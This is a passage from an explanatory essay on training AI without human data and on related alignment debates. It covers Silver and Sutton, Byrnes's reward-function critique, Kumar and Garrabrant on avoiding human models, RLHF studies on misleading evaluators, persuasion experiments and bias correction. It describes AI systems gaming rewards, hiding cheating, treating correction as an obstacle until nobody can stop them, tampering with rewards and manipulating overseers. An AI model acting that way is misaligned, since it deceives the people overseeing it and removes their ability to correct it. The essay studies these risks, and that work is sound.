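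Zhao and colleagues also reported what they called an "uh-oh moment". While inventing a task, a version built on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The training rewarded the proposer for difficult puzzles, so an aim of outsmarting the solver is close to what it was being taught. The contempt for people is harder to explain, because the reward did not involve them, and it may come from the human text used in pretraining. A single remark doesn't show that the model had a lasting goal, but it does show that such reasoning can go undetected when only the answers are checked. Zhao and colleagues called for work on safer training.

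The main model in Absolute Zero was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had been pretrained on a vast amount of human text and code. It could already write Python and follow written instructions before it generated its first task. The "Zero" in the name refers only to the data used in the later reinforcement learning, as it does in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Later systems have extended the idea from code to areas where answers are harder to check. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues trained two copies of a pretrained model, one to set questions and the other to answer them, and treated the solver's most common answer as the correct one. As the questions got harder, the most common answer was wrong more often. *SPICE* (2025), by Bo Liu and colleagues, has the question-setter work from documents that the solver cannot see. The documents provide reliable answers to the questions, but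 using them brings human text back into training.

Sutton himself is sceptical of invented training data. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. If they are right, a model could master every puzzle it can invent and still be unprepared for situations those puzzles don't cover.

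### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since set out to build a general system that learns from experience alone. He left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company registered in November 2025. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he describes the company's aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Huang and Lin, two of its investors, call the planned system a "superlearner" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. It would learn everything from basic movement to major intellectual discoveries through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation.

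This goes further than the essay. AlphaProof, one of the essay's main examples, began with human proofs, and the essay's plan for rewards uses a small amount of human feedback.

Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, announced its backing for Ineffable Intelligence in April 2026. By June the company had raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round and chosen Google Cloud as its preferred computing supplier, according to PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026). In September it named six more "cofounders", including veterans of Google DeepMind and the AI company InstaDeep, according to Kahn's (2026) *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. These announcements concern money, people and plans, and as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a general-purpose system trained without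 any human data.

One obstacle is getting started. Two Go networks that play at random still finish their games, and one of them wins, so they have a result to learn from at the start. A program that typed random characters would almost never produce working software or a valid proof, so its reward would stay at zero. Human text gives a system a starting point from which it sometimes succeeds. Silver and Sutton make a related point, that human data reduced the need for exploration. They expect better methods of exploration to fill the gap, but they do not explain in their essay how an agent without pretraining would begin.

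### The reward function that the essay leaves open

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will probably learn mainly from experience. He objects that they do not say which reward function would make such an agent care about people. The rules of Go determine who has won, but for an agent acting in the world, someone has to define success, and the agent will pursue that definition even where the person meant something else.

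Silver and Sutton do offer an approach. They would reward measured consequences, such as profit or energy use, but they accept that an agent maximising just one of these would not be an AI that users could steer. They suggest that a neural network should combine several signals according to the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be:

reward = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × sleep score + w₃ × step count

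The user would also say how satisfied they were. The agent would maximise the current reward while a separate training process kept adjusting that reward to increase the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton say that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning in this way.

They expect this to correct many mistakes. If an agent that made paperclips began to alarm people, the reward could change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people adjust the goals they set each other when someone games the system. They concede that the approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

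Byrnes finds the proposal vague, so he responds to the reading he thinks is most likely, in which feedback sets the weights on perhaps 100 signals. He argues that every setting of the weights would be dangerous if the agent were capable enough. The plan that scores highest on fitness might be to force the user to exercise for ever, under threat of death, and other weights would reward other forms of control. Feedback can only choose among the available reward functions, so it does not help if all of them are dangerous. Making the user's satisfaction the real goal would not help either, because the agent could coerce or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction.

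The exercise example is a case of specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Byrnes also expects goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent ends up pursuing something other than the reward. An agent of this type compares plans using a learned estimate of their value, and in a new situation that estimate can differ from the reward it would receive. His example is people who refuse an addictive drug because their learned values count against it, even though taking it would be highly rewarding to the brain. Some addicts also take medicine that blocks a drug's effects. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but to a programmer who had written the reward function, it would look like an agent rewriting its own instructions.

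Developers usually handle such problems by watching for bad behaviour and then changing the reward or the training. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and then fail suddenly, because an agent that plans far ahead would treat correction as another obstacle to plan around. It could behave well until nobody was able to stop it. Byrnes therefore rejects the assumption in Silver and Sutton's paperclip example that the fault will show while people can still fix it.

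Some of Byrnes's readers thought commercial pressure might solve the problem, because an agent that cheats on its tasks is not much use. That pressure gives developers a reason to remove the cheating they can detect, but it helps less with an agent that has learned to hide it. Another possible remedy is rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. Byrnes accepts that this might remove much of the incentive to seize control, but it would also remove the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive to Silver and Sutton.

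Silver and Sutton mention two further safeguards. Experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI's self-improvement. This would slow progress less in mathematics or software, where an agent can test its ideas on a computer. They also hope an agent could notice when its behaviour distressed people and change that behaviour.

Byrnes's account of motivation casts doubt on this last hope. Suppose someone sees a man queue for ice cream. They learn that the queue leads to ice cream, which is a reason to join it only if they already want some. Most people would also be drawn to join because they like to fit in, especially with people they admire. Byrnes thinks this desire to fit in comes from innate human drives. An agent without those drives could understand people very well and use that understanding as a hunter uses knowledge of animals. It would recognise distress without wanting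 to relieve it.

Byrnes thinks language models partly avoid this problem because pretraining turns what a model has observed directly into what it tends to do. A model can therefore pick up kind behaviour from kind writers without any desire to imitate them. An agent that learns only from its own experience can't learn kindness this way. If Byrnes is right, removing human data removes a source of decent behaviour along with the limits on performance, and the reward function has to produce that behaviour instead.

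### Social drives in place of human examples

Byrnes believes that a suitable reward function probably exists, because some people are both highly capable and kind. In his view, the human brain runs a form of reinforcement learning, with innate drives as its reward function. These drives make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and some of them concern other people. He proposes building versions of these social drives into an AI's reward function. The AI would still learn its behaviour by trial and error, not by being trained to reproduce what people do.

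Byrnes concentrates on two drives. The first, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it rewarding to think that another person feels good and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. This drive alone could be disastrous, since a powerful AI might strap everyone to a table and keep them on a heroin drip. The second, Approval Reward, makes it rewarding when another person feels good about the AI itself. In people, Byrnes argues, this drive leads to pride and an attachment to social norms. It can work even when nobody is watching, since people also care how they would look to someone they admire, even a fictional character. He hopes it would give an AI a reason to respect what people want for themselves. He would leave out related drives such as spite.

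An ordinary reward function can use measurements taken from outside the agent, such as an exam result or a step count. Byrnes's drives depend on what the agent is thinking, so the reward function has to identify which of the agent's internal patterns represent a person's happiness. Those patterns form during learning and have no labels. He leans towards finding them with interpretability tools, which examine the inside of a network, and using standard face and speech detectors to signal that the agent is dealing with a person. Nobody yet has a full account of how the human brain solves the equivalent problem, though Byrnes published a sketch of one in 2024 after years of work.

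The drives could also attach to the wrong things. An agent might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. If sympathy is too strong, the heroin drip problem returns, and if it is too weak, it has no effect. Byrnes infers that some range in between should work, but he admits that the argument isn't airtight and that he doesn't know where the range lies.

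Power is a harder problem because much decent behaviour may depend on the possibility of getting caught, and an AI far more powerful than everyone else could rule that out. After arguing both sides, Byrnes concluded that pride in being honest can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the designers set up the AI's drives correctly. Human experience offers limited evidence, since no person has ever had that much power over everyone else.

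Byrnes therefore prefers to aim for an AI that hates being confused, enjoys working things out and takes pride in telling people the truth even when they don't want to hear it. It would study the dangers of advanced AI and explain the options, leaving people to decide. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives he knows of are worse.

One reader questioned whether an agent's own reinforcement learning could make it care about the world. On this view, people care about real outcomes because evolution shaped them over many lifetimes, while an agent that learned only from its own rewards would tend to seek control of those rewards. Byrnes replied that an agent judges a plan by what it already values, so it could understand exactly how to tamper with its reward and still not want to, as a person can understand how a drug works without craving it. Tampering would become attractive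 only after the agent had tried it, so his reply depends on the agent never trying it, even by accident.

Another objection is to Byrnes's comparison between trusting an AI that has human-like drives and trusting the next generation of people, whose choices nobody can predict either. His critic answered that trusting the next generation is reasonable only because later generations have been able to repair the errors of earlier ones, whereas a powerful AI could make an error permanent. Byrnes agreed that such an AI would be a single point of failure for the whole future. It would also have to recognise people and represent their feelings accurately, because any mistake in how it represented them would lead to a mistake in its goals.

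## The safety case for AI that knows little about people

Another way to keep an AI from misrepresenting people is to have it model them as little as possible. Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for more work on this approach in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They recommend it only because it might be safer, and they expect a system without human models to be harder to build and use. They do not claim, as Silver and Sutton do, that human data limits what AI can do.

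Kumar and Garrabrant's case rests on a distinction between what people want on reflection and the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it. A city official who approves a plan after reading it for an hour uses such a procedure. Human models, in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, capture the procedure. Its results usually match what people want, but a system that searches hard for whatever wins approval will tend to find the cases where they don't. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone makes it a target.

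### Designs that please the auditor

Suppose developers have built a very capable AI and want it to design the mass transit system for a new city. They aren't certain it is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the outside world, using data from an invented city and then from some stranger ones. Each time, the AI produces a reasonable-looking design, with arguments and measurements to support it. The developers must then decide whether to let it design the real system.

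Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more readily if the AI had no model of humans. Such an AI doesn't know what impresses people, so it is unlikely to produce an impressive design unless the design is good. An AI that does model humans may have fitted its design partly to the auditors' tastes, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 1 per cent of the designs a system might produce are good, and all the good ones look good to the auditors. If 2 per cent of the bad designs also look good, then out of 10,000 designs the auditors would approve 100 good ones and 198 bad ones, so about 34 per cent of approved designs would be good. If the system then optimises for approval and raises the 2 per cent to 20 per cent, the auditors would approve 1,980 bad designs along with the same 100 good ones,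 and only about 5 per cent of approved designs would be good. The auditors could not notice the change, because each approved design would look as good as before.

If g is the share of designs that are good and f is the share of bad designs that look good, then:

chance that an approved design is good = g / (g + (1 − g) × f)

In this formula, a rise in g can offset the rise in f that comes with a human model. Knowing how far people will walk to a station helps in designing a good network as well as a persuasive one, so a human model may raise both. With f at 20 per cent, g would have to rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent to bring the result back to 34 per cent. The audit argument therefore holds only if knowledge of people improves a design's appearance much more than its quality.

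Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to an exam. A student's mark is a fairly good measure of what they know if they have studied the subject. But if they have practised on past papers instead, the mark reflects their ability to pass exams, and the higher it is, the less it reveals about their knowledge.

Removing the human model doesn't solve the problem completely. When auditors reject a strange design, the developers debug the system and try again, which also favours designs that get past the auditors. If 2 per cent of bad designs look good and the developers try 50 versions that all produce bad designs, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 per cent. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when people revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval every time it runs.

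Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an experiment close to the audit argument. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models to earn a score that stood in for human approval, then paid people to check the models' work. In one test, the models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and the checkers had three minutes for each. The training barely changed how often the answers were right. But when the score came from a general model of human preferences, the share of wrong answers that the checkers accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. In a programming test with a ten-minute limit, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. Models trained on whether their answers were correct misled the checkers far less often.

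These results are less solid than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind them and found that it cut the passages very short. They estimated that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. A system trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it can only learn to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues reran the training with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

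Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human checks. They also accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Their correction suggests that the incentive matters most when a system can't easily find the right answer. Designing a transit system for a new city could well be such a case, since nobody knows the right answer in advance.

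### Knowledge that makes mistakes worse

Even developers with a complete theory of safe AI could make mistakes implementing it. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want every system close to the intended design to be safe too. Suppose developers mean to give an AI a limited task, but one bug makes it pursue its objective without limit and another reverses the objective's sign, so it minimises what it should maximise. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, while one given a detailed measure of human wellbeing would look for whatever people would find worst.

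This argument is about the worst outcomes. An AI that pursued puzzles without limit might still take resources that people need to live, and its ignorance of people would give it no reason to stop. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that human models make the worst catastrophes more likely, whatever the overall risk of a catastrophe from bugs, because the worst ones depend on information about people.

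Knowledge of human values can also make an AI vulnerable, even if it has learned them correctly. Kidnappers threaten a child because they know the parents love the child. Similarly, anyone who wanted something from an AI that cared about people could threaten those people. An extortionist would have much less leverage over an AI that cared only about proving theorems. Kumar and Garrabrant treat this vulnerability as a problem of inadequate security.

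They also worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself matter morally, for example because it could feel pain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated beings "mind crime". If an AI tried out 1,000 ways of breaking bad news on a simulated patient who could suffer, it might cause real distress 1,000 times. Nobody knows how detailed a model would have to be to suffer.

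Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that human models make unexpected agents more likely, because people pursue goals. They think the increase is small and consider this argument weak. Unexpected agents are parts of a system with goals of their own, like the planners that Yudkowsky feared might form inside an imitator. Like the argument about simulated suffering, this one depends on the assumption that modelling human preferences tends to create something human-like inside the machine.

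### Manipulation and the evidence from persuasion

Manipulation is a more immediate concern. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn one into the other. Suppose a program predicts how customers will react to different replies and picks the one most likely to resolve their complaint. With a different selection rule, it could pick the reply most likely to stop them asking for a refund. A system with a good model of its overseers could also predict which mistakes they are likely to make and which loopholes they would miss. Two other AI safety researchers, Gorman and Armstrong, make the narrower claim that knowledge of human irrationality is dangerous.

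There is now good evidence that AI can influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

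The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

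In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the first three experiments, AI's effect on the opinions of the participants who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

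Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the source of AI's advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

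Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

AI's lead therefore seems to come largely from how much information it can deliver, and a system might deliver that information without knowing much psychology. But the experiments cannot show whether knowledge of people makes AI more persuasive. Every AI system tested was a language model pretrained on human text, and the researchers did not test a system that knew about the policies but little about people. The slowed AI was still about as persuasive as coached champions, but it kept its knowledge of people and may have used it to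 choose which dozen claims to make.

The researchers also told the AI systems to persuade people, and in the opinion experiments to do so by providing information. The results show what AI can do on request, but they are little evidence of whether a system would try to manipulate its overseers for its own ends. A system without human models might be worse at persuasion, as Kumar and Garrabrant expect, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

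### What the proposal gives up

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult. One problem is finding a use for an AI that knows nothing about people. Even if it could prove any theorem or assemble materials atom by atom, someone would still have to use these abilities to bring about a better future. It isn't obvious that giving people a very powerful tool that doesn't reflect their values would achieve that.

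Specifying what the AI should do is also a problem, because written instructions and reward functions both tend to leave out things people care about. This is one reason researchers want AI to work out what people mean, but that requires a model of people. Without one, people would have to translate each task into exact terms themselves or have another system do it, also without a model of people.

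Tasks also give an AI information about people. A task involving a transit system is hard to describe without describing the passengers it serves. Abstract puzzles reveal more about people if their designers chose them for their resemblance to practical human problems.

Finally, human models may work better. Developers may want to copy some human ways of thinking because they are effective, and those ways of thinking may carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. A developer who avoided human models could fall behind competitors who used them.

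Kumar and Garrabrant still thought the approach deserved more attention, because almost all the practical safety research of the time assumed human models. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a person judges which is right. They suggested that some of this research might work without human models if an algorithm, such as a proof checker, replaced the person. They also pointed to work that needs no human judge, such as containment and ways of limiting an AI's side effects. But they thought limits on side effects were most useful for an AI that acts in the world, and that such an AI probably needs to model people.

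### Garrabrant and Shah

Garrabrant returned to the subject in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then, his main reason for avoiding human models had changed to the difficulty of monitoring an AI that used them. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to tell from the inside of a system whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that was thinking about people meant to help them or to manipulate them. If a system is not supposed to think about people at all, its overseers only need to detect whether it is doing so, which is easier than detecting its intentions.

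Shah agreed that oversight is harder when a task is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about it. He argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and less on the source of its training feedback. His example was iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones for AI assistants. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process. Shah thought this could produce an AI that was excellent at physics but knew little about people.

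Garrabrant replied that the people involved would judge the system's reasoning as well as its answers, and that these judgements would teach it a lot about them. Shah said he had not appreciated this point and changed his view. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made the number up. In a system for sales or marketing it might add 1 per cent, because the task already requires so much knowledge of people.

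Garrabrant conceded that a system that can't learn to reason from people has to find its own way of reasoning, perhaps by a long search resembling evolution, and that the result could be alien and hard to understand. He said this danger differed in kind from that of manipulation, and he was not confident which was greater. He also accepted that developers would probably have adopted human feedback even if nobody had worried about safety, because it is much easier than writing a reward function.

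Shah accepted that a science system that knew little about people might be the safer choice when AI was only somewhat more capable than humans, because a system has to understand people to deceive them successfully. But a far more capable system with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about the outside world, including the people in it, and might do so very quickly. Garrabrant saw systems that knew little about people as a temporary way to gain something useful before people took on the harder problem of giving AI their values.

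Steven Byrnes, who was in the audience, doubted that these systems would be useful enough. An AI that couldn't deal with people would struggle to compete with one that could, and he didn't see how it could help make other AI safe. Garrabrant had suggested using one to develop brain scanning but couldn't offer a convincing plan based on physics as it is. Shah mentioned AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as proof that AI can do some science without learning from human reasoning, but he would still have bet against training a good general scientist this way.

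The conversation did not settle the main disagreement. Shah still would not have put resources into avoiding human models, and he thought iterated amplification was more than 100 times as likely to work. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every plan he knew of, so he wanted researchers to explore both approaches.

### After pretraining on human text

Kumar and Garrabrant thought developers should decide early whether to use human models. They argued that developers should model people either very well or not at all, depending on whether doing so is a good idea. The developers of the leading systems of 2026 have in effect chosen to use human models by pretraining on human text. For these systems, the hope that advanced AI might never acquire human models by default has therefore failed.

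Garrabrant's monitoring idea is also hard to apply to chatbots. An alarm that went off whenever a chatbot thought about people would go off constantly, because it has to consider what its user means. The overseers would then have to tell helpful thoughts about people from manipulative ones, which Garrabrant thought they could not do.

Self-generated training does not by itself revive the proposal, because a system trained without human text can still learn about people. Silver and Sutton's health assistant could build a detailed model of its user without having read anything written by anyone else. Developers who wanted to keep such an agent ignorant of people would also have to restrict its tasks and its contact with them, which would rule out most of the uses Silver and Sutton have in mind.

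The audit argument still has a practical use. Developers can't easily make a pretrained model forget what people find convincing, but they can avoid rewarding it for convincing people. Where a program can check the answer, they can train on correctness, which in Wen and colleagues' experiment produced models that misled people far less. They can also keep some checks out of training. In the transit example, these measures might stop the share of bad designs that look good from rising to 20 per cent, though a model that has read a lot of human writing could start above 2 per cent.

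Developers can also choose which tasks to give AI. Shah disagreed with Garrabrant about research priorities, but he too favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. A pretrained model that works on engineering problems still contains a great deal of information about people, but its training gives it less practice in using that information to influence them.

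## The arguments for and against removing human biases

A model pretrained on human text learns people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. Developers can correct the resulting cognitive biases in the model's own judgement or in its representation of how people judge.

Patients tend to like an operation more when they hear that "90 per cent survive" than when they hear that "10 per cent die", although both describe the same result. This is a framing effect, a change in choices that comes from wording alone. Removing this bias from an AI medical adviser's own judgement makes its advice better, because it should not rank an operation higher just because a research paper reported survival instead of deaths. But the adviser should still predict that a patient will react differently to the two descriptions, or it will explain the risk badly.

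A language model learns how people react and how to answer medical questions from the same text, so the two may be hard to separate in practice, and correcting one could change the other.

### Errors repeated across millions of decisions

The main argument for correcting an AI system's own judgement is that its errors can affect far more people than one doctor's. If the wording of a paper changes a doctor's recommendation for 2 patients in every 100, a doctor who advises 1,000 people a year gives 20 of them different advice because of the wording. An AI adviser with the same bias and 5 million patients would give 100,000 of them different advice. The doctor's patients can also get a second opinion from someone who read a different paper, whereas patients who consult the same AI again may get the same error.

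When a system is widely used, others also have an incentive to exploit its biases. If a manufacturer found that the adviser favoured treatments whose results were given as survival figures, it could word all its reports that way.

### A recommender that knows its users' weaknesses

Few people would defend a framing effect in an AI adviser's own judgement. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, go further and argue that AI should also know as little as possible about people's irrationality. They argue that it should instead learn people's preferences, from data that identifies them as preferences.

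One of their worries is that a system trained on behaviour will mistake an error for a preference and cater to it. The medical adviser might learn that patients respond well to survival figures, treat this as a preference, and stop mentioning deaths. Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment in which some users clicked on links because they couldn't find the information they wanted. A system that treated every click as a sign of satisfaction would have increased their frustration.

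Their other worry is exploitation, which they illustrate with a simulated video recommender. Each day it chooses one of 1,000 new videos and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Five numbers describe what the video offers, such as its genre and storyline, and five describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers. Another ten describe the user's preferences and susceptibility to each trick. All the numbers lie between 0 and 1, and

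chance of watching to the end = exp(−R² − P²)

Here R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and P is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Only preferences count towards the user's benefit:

benefit of watching = 10 − 100 × R²

A benefit of 0 means the video is exactly as good as whatever else the user would have done, so any video with R² above 0.1 wastes the user's time.

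In a hypothetical choice between two videos, the first suits the user's tastes (R² = 0.05) but not their weaknesses (P² = 0.75). The user has a 45 per cent chance of finishing it and would gain 5 points from watching. The second suits their tastes less well (R² = 0.13) but exploits their weaknesses better (P² = 0.13). The chance of finishing rises to 77 per cent, but the user would lose 3 points. A recommender designed to maximise completed views would pick the second video.

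Gorman and Armstrong averaged results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77 per cent of videos, but their average benefit was about −2.4. With one that always chose the video the user would most enjoy, users finished only 46 per cent, but their average benefit was about +3. A third recommender began with no knowledge of the user, and its success rate started below 40 per cent and rose as it learned.

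Two more recommenders started with half the information: one was given only users' preferences, and the other only their weaknesses. Both produced the same viewing figures, because the formula treats the two distances alike. At first, the recommender given users' preferences did them the least harm, and the one given users' weaknesses did the most. But each gradually inferred the missing half from what users watched, and the effects of both moved towards −2.4.

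The simulation assumes that tricks bring users no benefit, so it cannot show how harmful knowledge of people's weaknesses is in reality. It does show that keeping a system ignorant of those weaknesses may protect people only for a while. It also suggests that the recommender's goal matters more than its knowledge, since the harm came from maximising completed views.

A system that shares its user's goal can use the same knowledge to help them. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) starts from the finding that people who work with an AI tend to anchor on its recommendation. It describes one study of whether more time helps them adjust away from that anchor, and another that tests a strategy for deciding when to give them more time. A system whose model of people left out anchoring would have no reason to give them that time. Similarly, an adviser that knows about framing can tell the patient that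 out of 100 people, 90 survive and 10 die.

Gorman and Armstrong's advice therefore fits some systems better than others. They have in mind AI whose goals are still being developed, and AI with limited power whose goals differ from people's, such as a video recommender. An adviser built to sell as many operations as possible would belong in the second group, and patients might well be safer if it had no information about framing.

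### What people would want if they knew more

An older argument for correction is that people's mistakes hide what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him.

Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would also estimate how people would change by growing and learning together, and would act where their improved wishes agreed.

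A patient who refuses an operation on hearing that 10 per cent die, but would accept it on realising that 90 per cent survive, is in much the same position as Fred. Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation, because the person would readily agree once someone explained. In a medium-distance extrapolation, the person would agree only after long education and argument. In his example, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he himself thinks is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his decision. In a long-distance extrapolation, the present person could not understand what their improved self wanted.

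Some wishes stay contradictory or unpredictable however well the AI models them. A patient might regret having an operation but also regret refusing it. Yudkowsky called such contradictions "muddle" and wanted the AI to ask a programmer or shut down when there was too much of it. He also set a stricter standard for pushing people towards a future than for warning them away from one.

Yudkowsky did not explain how to calculate any of this. The AI takes its information about Fred, does "something complicated", and produces an account of what Fred wants. Yudkowsky pointed out that a procedure does not extrapolate someone's wishes just because it is called an extrapolation.

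Yudkowsky also warned people against treating each other this way, because they are bad at predicting what a friend would want after reflection and too inclined to interfere for the friend's own good. He thought they should go no further than the friend would readily accept. He thought AI needed different precautions, but his rule for people suits the medical adviser well. The adviser should describe the risk both ways and, if the patient still refuses, accept that.

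The further we extrapolate a person's wishes, the less the process resembles correcting a mistake. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical simulation. Giving the hunter-gatherer a scientist's education might help him get what he wants, but it might also change what he wants.

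### Biases that save time

Some biases may result from making good use of limited time, although the arguments for removal treat a bias as a defect. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, call a way of thinking resource-rational if it makes the best use of a mind's limited time and computing power.

Anchoring is their best-developed example. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder and three colleagues, 2017) models a person who starts from the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change to the estimate. The person is more likely to accept a change if it makes the estimate more plausible. After enough steps, the estimates would be right on average wherever they started. But each step takes time, so the person in the model takes the number of steps that minimizes the combined penalty for time and error. That number is small, so the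 estimate stays too close to the anchor.

A simplified version shows how this works. A doctor is estimating how many days a patient will need to recover. Careful thought would lead to 20 days, but a colleague has just mentioned 40. Suppose each step of thought removes a quarter of the remaining error, and the time it takes is as costly as being wrong by c days. After n steps:

total cost = 20 × 0.75ⁿ + c × n

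| Cost of a step (c) | Best number of steps | Final estimate | Share of the anchor's error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days | 14 | 20.4 days | 2% |
| 1 day | 6 | 23.6 days | 18% |
| 3 days | 2 | 31.3 days | 56% |

If a step is worthwhile only when it cuts the error by more than one day, the doctor should take the sixth step, which cuts it by about 1.2 days, but not the seventh, which would cut it by only 0.9. The doctor therefore does best to stop at 23.6 days, although more thought would give a more accurate answer. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, had already found that decisions can be reasonably accurate long before the starting value has lost its influence.

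Some direct evidence supports this account. In two experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they thought of the anchor themselves or the researchers supplied it. Earlier studies had found that time pressure, distraction and alcohol also reduce adjustment. Other results fit the account less well. Financial rewards for accuracy have usually not reduced anchoring on numbers that an experimenter supplied, perhaps because they help only when people know which way to adjust. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that grogginess after waking at night did not increase anchoring, although one would expect thinking to take more effort for a groggy person.

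The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is well known for a related defence of heuristics, or simple rules of thumb. In his view, as Lieder and Griffiths summarise it, people choose rules that suit the environments they live in, even though these rules ignore most of the available information. Ignoring information saves effort, and it can also make a judgement more accurate when there are few past cases to learn from. Leaving aside unavoidable noise,

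expected squared error = bias² + variance

where "bias" has its statistical meaning. A simple rule for predicting recovery might be 3 days too high on average but fairly stable, with a variance of 4 and a total of 13. A detailed rule might be right on average but depend heavily on which few patients it was based on, with a variance of 25. The simple rule would then be better until the doctor had seen enough patients to bring the detailed rule's variance below 13.

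These arguments are stronger as reasons to accept biases in people than as reasons to copy them into machines. As the table shows, the best amount of anchoring falls as thinking takes less time. An AI adviser that can take thousands of steps in a second should therefore anchor far less than a busy doctor, and one with millions of patient records has less need for rules that ignore most of that data.

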